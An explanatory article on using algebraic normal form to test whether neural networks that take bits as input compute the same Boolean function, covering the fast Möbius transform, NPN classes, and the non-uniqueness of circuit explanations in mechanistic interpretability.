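# Algebraic normal form for comparing the logic extracted from neural networks

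## Boolean functions, algebraic normal form and what it means for two networks to be equivalent

Algebraic normal form (ANF) is a standard way of writing a Boolean function, which assigns 0 or 1 to every string of n bits. An ANF is an XOR of ANDs of the input variables, with no negations. The AND of several bits is 1 when all of them are 1, and the XOR ("exclusive or") of several bits is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Every Boolean function has exactly one ANF. A neural network that takes bits as input and outputs a bit computes a Boolean function, whatever its weights are. If we can extract the functions of two such networks and write both in ANF, the networks compute the same function exactly when the two expressions are identical.

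The Russian mathematician Ivan Zhegalkin introduced algebraic normal form in 1927, when he showed that arithmetic on 0 and 1, with the rule 1 + 1 = 0, reproduces all of propositional logic. Irving Reed and David Muller rediscovered it in 1954 while working on error-correcting codes and switching circuits. It is therefore also called the Zhegalkin polynomial or the Reed–Muller expansion.

### A neuron as a Boolean function

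A neuron in a network multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through an activation function. The step activation outputs 1 when the sum reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) studies networks whose inputs are 0 or 1 and whose neurons all use the step activation. Every neuron in such a network takes bits and outputs a bit, so each neuron computes a Boolean function, and so does the whole network, even though the weights are real numbers. A network also computes a Boolean function as a whole if its hidden neurons use the ReLU activation max(0, x), which outputs a real number, as long as the network's inputs are bits and a threshold turns its final score into 0 or 1.

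Shi and colleagues give a neuron with three inputs A, B and C that outputs 1 when 1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C is at least 0.52. They also draw it in a simpler version, which outputs 1 when A + B − C is at least 1. (In these sums the plus sign is ordinary addition.) With three inputs there are only eight cases to check:

| A B C | 1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C | at least 0.52? | A + B − C | at least 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
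| 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 0 1 | −1.05 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 0 1 0 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 1 1 | −0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 0 0 | 1.15 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 0 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 1 0 | 2.10 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 1 1 | 1.05 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The outputs, 0 0 1 0 1 0 1 1, form the function's truth table. Both neurons have this truth table, although they have no weight or threshold in common.

Comparing the weights would have missed this, partly because of symmetries, which are changes to the weights that leave the network's function the same. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys them. Swapping two hidden neurons together with their incoming and outgoing weights changes the list of weights but not the function, so a layer of ten hidden neurons has 10!, or 3,628,800, equivalent orderings. In a ReLU network, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias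 by any positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number also leaves the output unchanged.

Two networks can compute the same function even when no such symmetry relates their weights. Rescaling cannot turn the neuron with decimal weights into the one with whole-number weights, because the weights on A and B are in the ratio 1.15 to 0.95 in the first and 1 to 1 in the second. The neurons still agree because their inputs are bits, which produce only a few distinct sums, so the weights and threshold can change somewhat without affecting the output. Among the eight sums of the decimal neuron, the largest below the threshold is 0.10 and the smallest that reaches it is 0.95, so any threshold above 0.10 and up to 0.95 gives the same function. Networks with the same architecture and weights always compute the same function, but networks with different weights may or may not.

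### The definition, and why the form is unique

For a function f of n bits x_1, …, x_n, the ANF is

f(x) = XOR, over all subsets S of {1, …, n}, of a_S · (the product of the x_i with i in S),

where each coefficient a_S is 0 or 1. The product of some bits is the same thing as their AND. Each product that appears is a monomial, its degree is the number of variables in it, and the degree of the function is the degree of its largest monomial. The empty subset gives the constant monomial 1. From here on, a plus sign inside an ANF means XOR. The example neuron has the ANF

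A + B + AB + AC + BC,

which has degree 2. At A = 1, B = 1, C = 0 it gives 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 1, as the table requires.

One way to derive this expression is by algebra. NOT x is 1 + x, x OR y is x + y + xy, a bit times itself is itself, and a bit plus itself is 0. Shi and colleagues describe the neuron as outputting 1 if C is 0 and at least one of A and B is 1, or if C is 1 and both A and B are 1. These two cases exclude each other, so XOR can join them, and the function is (1 + C)(A + B + AB) + ABC. Multiplying out gives A + B + AB + AC + BC + ABC + ABC, and the two copies of ABC cancel.

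The coefficients can also be computed from the truth table, without a formula for f. *Periodic Fourier representation of Boolean functions* (2018) gives the rule that a_S is the XOR of f over all inputs whose ones lie within S. For the monomial AC, those inputs are 000, 100, 001 and 101, where the neuron outputs 0, 1, 0 and 0, so the coefficient is 1. For ABC, the XOR covers all eight inputs. The neuron outputs 1 on four of them, an even number, so the coefficient is 0.

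The rule follows from a parity argument. At the input whose ones are exactly the positions in T, a monomial equals 1 exactly when all its variables lie in T, so f at that input is the XOR of a_R over all subsets R of T. When these values are XORed over all subsets T of S, each a_R appears once for every T between R and S, which is 2^(|S|−|R|) times. This number is even unless R = S, so all the other coefficients cancel and only a_S remains.

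We can show by counting that every Boolean function f of n bits has exactly one ANF. It has at least one, which we can build by taking, for each input on which f is 1, the product that is 1 only there, with 1 + x_i as the factor wherever the input has a zero. We then XOR these products together and multiply out. An ANF includes or omits each of the 2^n possible monomials, so there are 2^(2^n) possible ANFs. A Boolean function assigns 0 or 1 to each of the 2^n inputs, so there are also 2^(2^n) functions (256 for three bits). Since there are as many ANFs as functions and every function has at least one, no function can have two.

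### The fast transform

Applying the coefficient rule to each subset separately repeats a great deal of work. Barbier, Cheballah and Le Bars (2020), in *On the computation of the Möbius transform*, describe the usual shortcut, the butterfly algorithm, which handles one variable at a time. Write the truth table as a row of 2^n bits. For a chosen variable, pair up the positions that differ only in that variable, and replace the entry where the variable is 1 by the XOR of the two entries. Do this once for every variable. On the example neuron the passes look like this:

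| | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth table | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After the pass for C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After the pass for B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| After the pass for A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Monomial | 1 | C | B | BC | A | AC | AB | ABC |

For example, in the pass for C, the entry at 011 becomes 1 XOR 0 = 1 because its partner at 010 is 1. After the last pass, the entries for B, BC, A, AC and AB are 1, and these are the terms of the ANF found by algebra.

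Each pass takes 2^(n−1) XORs, one per pair, so the whole transform takes n·2^(n−1). For three bits, the transform needs 12 XORs, while applying the coefficient rule subset by subset needs 19. For 20 bits, the transform needs about 10.5 million and the direct rule about 3.5 billion. Barbier and colleagues also show that the order of the passes does not matter and that the transform is its own inverse, so running it on the bottom row of bits brings back the truth table. The main obstacle is that the truth table has 2^n entries, which alone fill about 137 gigabytes at 40 inputs.

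### What equivalence means, and how the ANF tests it

Two networks are functionally equivalent on a stated set of inputs if they give the same output on every input in that set. When the set is all 2^n bit strings of length n, the networks are equivalent exactly when their ANFs are identical.

When the ANFs of f and g differ, they can also be used to find inputs on which the networks disagree. The difference function, f XOR g, is 1 exactly on those inputs, and its ANF consists of the monomials that occur in only one of the two ANFs. One such input is found by taking a monomial of lowest degree in the difference function's ANF and setting its variables to 1 and all others to 0. Every other monomial in that ANF is 0 on this input, so the difference function is 1 and the networks must disagree.

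Suppose further training lowered the threshold of the decimal neuron from 0.52 to 0.05. The sum at A = 1, B = 0, C = 1 is 0.10, which now reaches the threshold, and the ANF becomes A + B + AB + BC + ABC. The difference function is AC + ABC. Setting only the variables in its lowest-degree monomial, AC, to 1 gives the input 101, the only one whose output changed.

Comparing ANFs shows whether two networks are equivalent, but the number of differing monomials is a poor measure of how much they disagree. Barbier and colleagues state that the function that is 1 only on input u is the XOR of all monomials that contain every variable set to 1 in u. Networks that disagree only on the all-zeros input therefore differ in all 2^n monomials, while networks that disagree only on the all-ones input differ in one. Networks that disagree on half of all inputs can also differ in just one monomial, such as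 the single variable A.

Equivalence also depends on the stated set of inputs. Often the input encoding can produce only some of the bit strings, called the valid inputs. Let A stand for "the applicant is under 30" and B for "the applicant is over 60". No valid input has A = B = 1, so the monomial AB is always 0, and a network with the ANF A + B + AC + BC is equivalent to the example neuron on every valid input, even though their ANFs differ. On a restricted set, identical ANFs are still sufficient for equivalence but no longer necessary, so the test is whether the difference function is 0 on all valid inputs.

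Functional equivalence also leaves out the mechanism, the intermediate steps by which a network reaches its output. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) compares the internal representations of two models to test whether they implement the same algorithm. Two networks can have identical ANFs and still fail this test.

### Other ways to write the same function

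A representation is a canonical form if two functions are equal exactly when their descriptions are identical. The truth table is canonical, and as Barbier and colleagues point out, it takes 2^n bits, just as the full list of ANF coefficients does. One can read the number of inputs with output 1 directly from the truth table, and the degree from the ANF.

Logicians more often write functions as an OR of ANDs in which variables can be negated. Such formulas are easy to read but generally not unique. The example neuron can be written as A¬C ∨ B¬C ∨ ABC or as AB ∨ A¬C ∨ B¬C, where ¬ means NOT and ∨ means OR. Programs that search for short formulas don't guarantee a unique form, since the widely used minimiser Espresso is a heuristic that may not find the shortest one. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) describes a canonical version, which has one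 full-length AND for each input on which the function is 1 and is therefore the truth table in another notation.

A decision diagram is a graph of yes/no tests on the inputs that ends in 0 or 1. In an ordered binary decision diagram (OBDD), every path tests the variables in the same order. Merging duplicate parts and dropping redundant tests leaves exactly one diagram per function for a given order. The example neuron needs four tests in both the order A, B, C and the order C, A, B, but the two graphs are different. Two networks therefore have to be compared using the same order, whereas the ANF doesn't require choosing one.

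Which form is shortest depends on the function. The XOR of 20 bits has 20 monomials in its ANF but needs 524,288 terms as an OR of ANDs. The function that is 1 only when all 20 bits are 0 can be written as a single AND of negated variables, but its ANF contains all 1,048,576 monomials. Most functions have a long ANF. *Low-Degree Polynomials Extract from Local Sources* (2022) defines a random polynomial by setting each permitted coefficient to 1 with probability 1/2. If all degrees are permitted, this is the same as choosing a Boolean function at random, so a random function has about half of all 2^n monomials. For 20 bits, the mean is 524,288 and the standard deviation is only 512. Trained networks are not random functions, though, and even for a single neuron the number of monomials depends on the weights.

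### Published work on comparing networks this way

The ANF of the three-input neuron, and the comparisons above that use it, are hand calculations from the weights that Shi and colleagues reported. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to write the functions of two trained networks in ANF and compare them. Existing studies do one half of this or the other.

In the closest related work, *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026), Lou, Yan and colleagues compare large language models. They give two models the same prompt, mask its words or phrases in every combination, and record a score for how strongly each model still favours a particular next word. A prompt with n maskable parts defines a function from n bits to a real number. They break this function into "interactions", contributions that apply when all the words in some set are present (AND) or when at least one is (OR).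 An interaction counts as shared if it appears in both models with the same sign. Each prompt yields about 50 to 150 interactions of noticeable size, and the shared ones tend to involve fewer words and account for most of the score.

The formula for AND interactions is close to the one for ANF coefficients. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) computes the contribution of a set S as a sum over the subsets of S, as in the coefficient rule, but with alternating plus and minus signs and ordinary addition. For the example neuron, this gives A + B − AB − AC − BC + 2ABC. The terms with odd coefficients are the terms of the ANF.

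The method's explanations are not unique. AND interactions alone would be, but an OR can always be rewritten with ANDs, so the same function can have several explanations that mix the two. Chen and colleagues show a toy function that three ANDs and one OR explain as well as six ANDs do. They also extracted the 100 strongest interactions twice from one BERT language model on one sentence, starting from different initial values, and the two sets overlapped by only 21%. They therefore look for interactions that several networks share. This seems reasonable for finding stable patterns, but some of the agreement it finds comes from the search itself, and it cannot prove that two networks are equivalent.

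Other studies do use exact Boolean descriptions, but for different purposes. *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2017) turns a network into a Boolean formula and runs a SAT solver on it, a program that finds an input making a formula true or proves that there is none. The paper mainly examines whether small changes to an input can change a network's answer. A solver can also search for an input on which two networks differ, though how long this takes is hard to predict. *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (Ghoukasian and Kratsios, 2026) goes in the opposite direction. It learns a logic circuit from part of a truth table, corrects it in stages joined by XOR, and then compiles the circuit into a ReLU network. *Tunable Quantum Neural Networks for Boolean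 Functions* (Pham Ngoc and Wiklicky, 2020) uses the ANF itself to design a quantum circuit with one gate per monomial.

*Neural Ideals and Neural Codes* (Yerrapati, Dixit and Shukla, 2026) uses the most similar algebra. It records which neurons of a trained network are on or off for the inputs of each class, and describes each collection of patterns by polynomials with XOR as addition. It tries this on a small XOR network and on handwritten digits. However, the variables in these polynomials stand for neurons, while those in an ANF stand for inputs. Reordering the hidden neurons changes the polynomials but not the network's function, so comparing two networks this way would run into the same difficulty as comparing their weights.

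## A small network that learned XOR: one function, many possible circuits

Networks with the same ANF can compute their output by different steps. Comparing those steps as well would assume that a network's steps have one correct description. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using a network small enough to check every candidate description. The network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each and one output, and they trained it to compute XOR.

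Their study belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Researchers often look for a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour on its own. They accept a circuit, or an account of what it does, if it passes certain tests. Méloux and colleagues asked whether only one explanation passes these tests, and found that tens of thousands do for the XOR network.

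### Finding circuits and interpreting them as logic gates

One way to explain a network is to find a circuit first and then work out what its units do. The XOR network has 18 connections (6 from the inputs, 9 between the hidden layers and 3 to the output), so there are 2^18, or 262,144, ways to keep or delete them. Most of these give wrong answers or differ only in connections that lead nowhere. Méloux and colleagues enumerated the candidates and found 85 circuits that compute XOR with perfect accuracy.

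They then assigned logic gates to the units of each circuit. A hidden unit outputs a real number, so this requires a cutoff, with values on one side counting as 1 and those on the other as 0. Once a unit's inputs and output are bits, one can look for gates that fit them, such as AND or NOR. Each circuit had 535.8 valid gate interpretations on average, or about 45,500 for the whole network.

### Starting from an algorithm

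The other way is to propose an algorithm and then look for the units that carry out its steps. For example, one algorithm for XOR computes p = x1 OR x2 and q = NOT (x1 AND x2), then p AND q. To claim that a network uses this algorithm, we have to say which hidden units hold p and which hold q.

Researchers test such a mapping by intervening on the intermediate values. On the input 11, p is 1 and q is 0, so the output is 0. On 01, q is 1. If we run the network on 11 but overwrite the units that supposedly hold q with their values from the run on 01, the output should change to 1 according to the algorithm. A mapping is perfect if the network's output matches the algorithm's after every such swap, and minimal if it includes no unnecessary units.

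This test is stricter than checking outputs because it also checks what the network would do if an intermediate value were different. Méloux and colleagues still found 159 perfect minimal mappings when they tried only two candidate algorithms. So an algorithm can pass the test in several places in the same network, and passing doesn't rule out a competing algorithm.

The counts grew as the hidden layers got wider. Wider layers leave more room for alternatives, since two hidden layers of five units would have 40 connections and about 1.1 trillion ways to choose which ones to delete. A 2026 follow-up, *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, also found more equivalent circuits in wider networks trained on Boolean tasks. Training methods that encourage sparse networks were only weakly associated with having a unique circuit.

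### What the ANF settles and what it discards

Méloux and colleagues count 56 Boolean formulas of depth three or less that compute XOR. They don't use ANF, so the expansions that follow are hand calculations added to their results. Here are two ways to compute XOR, with the ANF of each intermediate value:

| Formula | Intermediate values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (x1 OR x2) AND NOT (x1 AND x2) | x1 + x2 + x1x2 and 1 + x1x2 | x1 + x2 |
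| (x1 AND NOT x2) OR (NOT x1 AND x2) | x1 + x1x2 and x2 + x1x2 | x1 + x2 |

In the first row, multiplying the two intermediate values gives x1 + x2 plus four copies of x1x2, which cancel. The other 54 formulas must also reduce to x1 + x2, because the ANF of a function is unique. The 85 circuits must too, since they all have the right output on all four inputs.

But the same cancellation removes the intermediate values, so x1 + x2 alone does not show whether a network computed an OR along the way.

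### An ANF for every hidden unit

One fix is to write an ANF for each hidden unit as well as for the output. This distinguishes the two formulas in the table because their intermediate values have different ANFs.

It also removes some differences between gate interpretations that don't matter. Suppose two first-layer units compute u = 1 + x1x2 and v = x1 + x2 + x1x2, and a second-layer unit outputs 1 only when both are 1. We could call this unit an AND gate or an XNOR gate, which outputs 1 when its inputs are equal. The two gates disagree only when u and v are both 0, which never happens. Both are x1 + x2 when written in terms of x1 and x2.

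The paper's appendix describes a second XOR network, which has 59 perfect circuits, and lists 24 gate interpretations. When we write the hidden units of these interpretations in ANF, only 6 different sets of expressions remain, because the other differences concerned combinations of values that never occur.

The six that remain come from the choice of cut. One neuron in that network is 1 + x1x2 (NAND) under one cut and 1 + x1 + x2 + x1x2 (NOR) under another. This can happen whenever a unit takes more than two values. With made-up values, it looks like this:

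| Input | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 | ANF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit's value | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | |
| Cut at 0.7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 + x1 + x2 + x1x2 |
| Cut at 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 + x1x2 |

The next layer receives the real number, so neither cut is part of the network. If two people analyse the same network with different cuts, they can get different ANFs for its hidden units and wrongly conclude that they analysed different networks. A fixed rule, such as always cutting at 0.5, would prevent this, but a small change in a unit's output could then change its ANF. For example, if further training moved the middle value from 0.45 to 0.55, the unit would change from NOR to NAND.

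The repair therefore works only for units with two values, where the cut doesn't matter except for which value we call 1.

### Comparing hidden units that have no shared names

Another problem, even with two-valued units, is that we don't know which hidden unit in one network corresponds to which in the other, although both networks have the same inputs x1 and x2. One network may also have a unit that is 1 when x1 OR x2 is true, while the other has a unit that is 1 when x1 OR x2 is false and later weights that compensate.

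Hidden units are easy to compare if we write each one in terms of the network's inputs. We ignore the order of the units, and we ignore the constant 1 in each ANF because 1 + f is the negation of f. But these ANFs can be very long when a network has many inputs. A unit's ANF may be much shorter when written in terms of the units that feed directly into it. With four such units, it has at most 16 monomials. The variables are then hidden units without shared names, so we have to check whether two functions are equal up to permuting and negating their inputs.

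Chip designers have studied this question because it helps them reuse circuits. *Efficient NPN Classification for Large Functions using Graph Neural Network* (2026) explains that one logic circuit can serve for every function in such a class if we rewire its inputs and add or remove inverters. The usual classes, called NPN classes, also allow negating the output. *Enhanced Fast Boolean Matching based on Sensitivity Signatures Pruning* (2021) reports that the 65,536 functions of four variables fall into 222 NPN classes. Without output negation, there are 402 classes, a count we get from Burnside's lemma, a standard formula for counting things up to symmetry.

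The ANF is not canonical for these classes, because renaming usually changes it. *Efficient NPN Classification* gives an example with three inputs which, written as a formula, is a AND (b OR c). Negating all the inputs and permuting them turns it into (NOT c) AND NOT (a AND b). Their ANFs are

ab + ac + abc and 1 + c + ab + abc.

The number of monomials has increased from three to four. The increase can be much larger. For example, the AND of four variables has one monomial, but negating all its inputs gives a function with 16.

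Permuting or negating the inputs, or negating the output, does not change a function's degree. Permuting the inputs only relabels the monomials. Negating an input a replaces it by 1 + a, which leaves each monomial containing a in place and adds one of lower degree. The new monomials cannot cancel those of the highest degree, so the number of highest-degree monomials also stays the same. Negating the output adds only a constant. If two units have different degrees, no renaming can make them equal. Many classes share a degree, however, because functions of four variables fall into 402 classes but have only five possible degrees (0 to 4).

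To get a canonical form, we can write the ANFs of all the renamed versions of a function and keep the one that comes first in some fixed order. For four inputs there are 2^4 · 4! = 384 versions. *Fast Exact NPN Classification with Influence-aided Canonical Form* (2023) gives 2^(n+1) · n! versions when the output can also be negated, which is about 7.4 billion for ten inputs. The paper reduces the search by using each variable's influence, the probability that flipping the variable changes the output. Negating inputs doesn't change the influences, so a variable can only be matched with one of equal influence.

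The same renaming has to work for the whole layer, so matching units one at a time is not enough. Suppose the second layer of one network computes uv and u(1 + v), and the second layer of another computes uv and (1 + u)(1 + v). Each of these functions is an AND of two possibly negated inputs, so renaming can turn any one into any other. But the XOR of the first pair is u, and the XOR of the second is 1 + u + v. No renaming turns a function of one variable into a function of two, so the layers are different.

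Renaming doesn't solve the problem of the cut either. NOR is 1 on one input combination and NAND on three, and permuting or negating inputs can't change those counts. They become equivalent if we may also negate the output, but so do AND and OR. *Computational core and fixed-point organisation in Boolean networks* notes that the 16 functions of two variables form only four NPN classes, and one of these contains eight functions, including AND, OR, NAND and NOR. Comparing circuits only up to NPN equivalence would miss many of the differences between mechanisms that we wanted to find.

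### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues don't think the lack of a unique explanation is necessarily a failure. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if people can use it to predict and manipulate the network's behavior, and several explanations can meet that standard. They argue that if understanding does require a unique explanation, the field needs stricter criteria. They also mention the "inner interpretability" framework, which would validate an explanation by combining several kinds of evidence.

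The pragmatic answer seems reasonable for explaining one network but works less well for comparing two. If we pick one acceptable explanation for each network, a difference between the explanations may only reflect our choices. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, later recommended reporting the whole set of equally good explanations, which for the appendix example would mean keeping all six sets of ANFs. Two networks with no explanations in common would probably differ in mechanism, but some overlap would be weak evidence that they share a mechanism if the sets of explanations are large. Sun and Toneva avoid the choice because their test doesn't require extracting an algorithm.

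*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't settle the choice, because many incompatible circuits remain even among the minimal ones, and some minimal explanations are mirror images of each other. "Minimal" also has several meanings. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) builds a toy network whose output is v1 + v2 + v3 + v4 + v5, with + as XOR, where v2 cancels v3 and v4 cancels v5. Removing v2 alone leaves v3 uncancelled and can change the output, but removing both has no effect. A search that tries deleting one part at a time can therefore stop at a circuit that is larger than necessary.

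Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more optimistic in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). They argue that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, and that how well an explanation fits a model is well defined. This is compatible with the XOR results, since a well-defined measure of fit can still give many explanations the same score. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes the similar point that even if each network implements one true algorithm, the evidence still has to single it out.

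Similar results have since appeared for language models, which are much larger than the XOR network. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for circuits that choose the right name to complete a sentence, and penalised each new search for reusing connections. They found two circuits with 100% accuracy, one with 1,158 connections and the other with 1,289, that share only 96. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons in three small language models. Overwriting a whole group changed the model's preferred answer in 28 cases, and in 17 of these, overwriting either of two subsets with no neuron in common was enough to change it. This was more common when the model was less sure of its original answer, though Yavuz chose the cutoff for "less sure" after seeing some of the results.

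Circuits with different connections may work the same way. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia language models, using sets of words that ranged from rare to common. The circuits had different connections, but those found with one set of words generally worked on the others, and swapping internal values between the sets revealed no difference in the computation. The same tests detected a difference in small models trained to use two separate rules. So some of the 85 XOR circuits may share a mechanism and differ only in spare connections.

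In other cases the mechanisms do seem to differ. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for pairs of variants of the same task, such as active and passive sentences. Each circuit worked on the other's variant in only 43 of 136 pairs.

XOR has only four possible inputs, and all 85 circuits are right on all of them, so testing on bit strings can't distinguish the circuits. *How Far Can Observation Take Us?*, part of a 2026 series of forum posts that replicates the XOR result on a smaller network, tried noisy and rescaled inputs instead. In a network trained without noise, one circuit tolerated noise better and another did better on inputs far from the training data, so the tests didn't consistently favor one circuit. A later post, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, swapped internal values between runs, both inside and outside each circuit.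 These swaps identified one set of neurons as the best explanation, but the different ways of connecting those neurons scored identically.

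## What a single neuron looks like as an XOR of ANDs

Each hidden unit of the XOR network depends on only two inputs, so its ANF has at most four monomials. A neuron in a larger network can have hundreds of inputs. The length of its ANF depends on its weights and threshold, and we can calculate this length exactly when all the weights are equal.

### Neurons that count their inputs

Suppose all n weights are 1 and the threshold is k, so the neuron outputs 1 when at least k of its inputs are 1. By the coefficient rule, a monomial with d variables appears in the ANF if the neuron outputs 1 on an odd number of the inputs whose ones lie within those d variables. Exactly C(d, j) of these inputs have j ones, where C(d, j) is the number of ways to choose j things out of d. We therefore need to know whether this sum is odd:

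C(d, k) + C(d, k+1) + … + C(d, d).

Pascal's rule, C(d, j) = C(d−1, j−1) + C(d−1, j), splits each term into a sum of two. C(d−1, k−1) then occurs once, and every other nonzero term occurs twice. The doubled terms add an even number, so a monomial of degree d appears exactly when C(d−1, k−1) is odd.

By Lucas' formula, C(a, b) is odd exactly when every 1 in the binary form of b is also a 1 in the binary form of a. For the majority of 5 inputs, k is 3, so k − 1 is 2, or 10 in binary. The values 2 (10) and 3 (11) for d − 1 meet this condition, and 4 (100) does not. The ANF therefore consists of all monomials of degrees 3 and 4, for a total of 10 + 5 = 15. The majority of 3 has 3 monomials, and the majority of 7 has 35.

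A counting neuron's output depends only on the number of ones in its input, so its ANF contains either all monomials of a given degree or none. *A Note on a Conjecture for Balanced Elementary Symmetric Boolean Functions* (2012) writes every such function in this form. Comparing two counting neurons therefore takes n + 1 bits, one per degree, instead of 2^n.

The number of monomials jumps around as the threshold changes. These are hand calculations for 20 inputs:

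| Threshold k | Degrees that appear | Monomials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (OR) | 1 to 20 | 1,048,575 |
| 8 | 8 and 16 | 130,815 |
| 9 | 9 to 16 | 783,275 |
| 16 | 16 | 4,845 |
| 17 | 17 to 20 | 1,351 |
| 20 (AND) | 20 | 1 |

Raising the threshold from 8 to 9 changes the output only on inputs with exactly eight ones, which are 12% of all inputs. But the XOR of the two threshold functions contains every monomial of degrees 8 to 15, or 86% of all possible monomials.

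Training rarely produces equal weights, but a neuron with unequal weights can still be a counting neuron. *Extracting Boolean and Probabilistic Rules from Trained Neural Networks* (Liu, Melkman and Akutsu, 2020) gives an example with weights 0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4 and threshold 0.8, which outputs 1 when at least two of its inputs are on. To test whether a neuron with positive weights outputs 1 exactly when at least k inputs are on, they check that its k smallest weights together reach the threshold and its k − 1 largest do not.

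### Negating some of the variables

The OR of 20 inputs has a long ANF only because an ANF can't contain negations. Write x̄ for NOT x. The OR is 0 only when all the inputs are 0, so it equals

1 + x̄_1 x̄_2 ⋯ x̄_20,

which has two terms instead of 1,048,575. Forms in which each variable is either always negated or never negated are known as fixed-polarity Reed–Muller forms. There are 2^n ways to choose which variables to negate, and *Unification of Signal Transform Theory* (2026) notes that every function has exactly one expansion for each choice. The ANF is the expansion with no negations.

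Any of these forms can be used to compare two networks, as long as both networks use the same one. Mixing forms can make equal functions look different. For example, the OR of a and b is a + b + ab without negations, but 1 + āb̄ with both variables negated. Mixing forms can also make different functions look equal, since 1 + yz is an OR if y and z stand for ā and b̄, but a NAND if they stand for a and b.

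The best set of variables to negate for one network can be the worst for the other. If one network computes the OR of 20 inputs and the other computes their AND, negating every variable shortens the OR to two terms but lengthens the AND from one term to 1,048,576. Negating ten of the variables is a good compromise, giving 1,025 terms for the OR and 1,024 for the AND.

*Minimization of AND-XOR Expressions with Decoders for Quantum Circuits* (2026) also defines a looser form, in which a variable may be negated in some terms and not in others, as long as no two terms contain the same set of variables. This form can be shorter still, but it isn't canonical. For example, b + ab and āb are the same function, and both meet the definition.

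For a single neuron, we can use the signs of the weights as a guide to which variables to negate. Since −5x equals 5x̄ − 5, we can make a negative weight positive by negating its input and raising the threshold. Liu and colleagues use this to rewrite 3x_1 − 5x_2 + 6x_3 ≥ 5 as 6x_3 + 5x̄_2 + 3x_1 ≥ 10. In this form, it is clear that the neuron computes x_3 AND x̄_2 and that x_1 never matters. With C negated, the three-input neuron of Shi and colleagues is the majority of A, B and C̄, which has three monomials instead of five.

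Negations can't keep the majority function short as the number of inputs grows. Boyar and Find (2014), in *Constructive Relationships Between Algebraic Thickness and Normality*, also let each new variable be an XOR of several inputs, negated or not, as long as the change of variables is reversible. This helps with three inputs, where the majority ab + ac + bc equals (a + c)(b + c) + c, which has two terms in the new variables a + c, b + c and c. But they prove that the number of terms for n inputs must still grow at least as fast as 2^(k·n^(1/6)) for some constant k > 0. A shorter expression would give a small circuit with three layers of gates, and Alexander Razborov had already proved that no such circuit computes majority. The sixth root grows slowly, so the bound is weak for neurons with a few dozen inputs.

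### Extracting rules as ORs of ANDs

Early work on extracting logic from networks used ORs of ANDs. In *Extracting Propositions from Trained Neural Networks*, Tsukimoto (1997) approximated each unit by a Boolean function. Finding the best approximation takes exponential time, so Tsukimoto gave a polynomial-time algorithm and tested it on data about votes and mushrooms. The algorithm works for any unit with a monotone activation function, including the sigmoid.

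According to Liu and colleagues, the algorithm is fast only if the user limits how many variables an AND may contain. It may not find the function if the limit is too low, and may take too long if the limit is too high. This problem is severe for the majority of 17 inputs, where every AND needs at least nine variables and the full rule has 24,310 ANDs.

Liu and colleagues extended the approach to short rules that are not ORs of ANDs. They first make all weights positive and sort them. If the largest weight, on input x_1, reaches the threshold alone, the rule is "x_1 OR the rest". If the other weights together fall short of the threshold, the rule is "x_1 AND the rest". They then repeat the test on the rest with the new threshold. If neither condition holds, they look for a counting rule. If that fails, they split the neuron into the cases x_1 = 1 and x_1 = 0 and start again on each.

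The neuron 0.5x_1 + 0.4x_2 + 0.1(x_3 + x_4 + x_5 + x_6) ≥ 1 computes x_1 AND x_2 AND (x_3 OR x_4 OR x_5 OR x_6). Tsukimoto's method gives this function as an OR of four ANDs. The function's ANF has 15 monomials.

Like ORs of ANDs, these rules are not canonical. Another of their neurons has weights 12, 11, 11, 10, 10, 10 and 1 and threshold 29. It outputs 1 when at least three of its first six inputs are on, but the small seventh weight makes the test for counting rules fail, so the algorithm returns a long nested formula. Without the seventh input, which never affects the output, the algorithm would return the short counting rule. The ANF has the same 35 monomials with or without the seventh input.

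Parity, the XOR of all n inputs, has n terms in ANF but 2^(n−1) terms as an OR of ANDs. Flipping any one bit changes the parity, so an AND that left out a variable would be 1 on some input where parity is 0.

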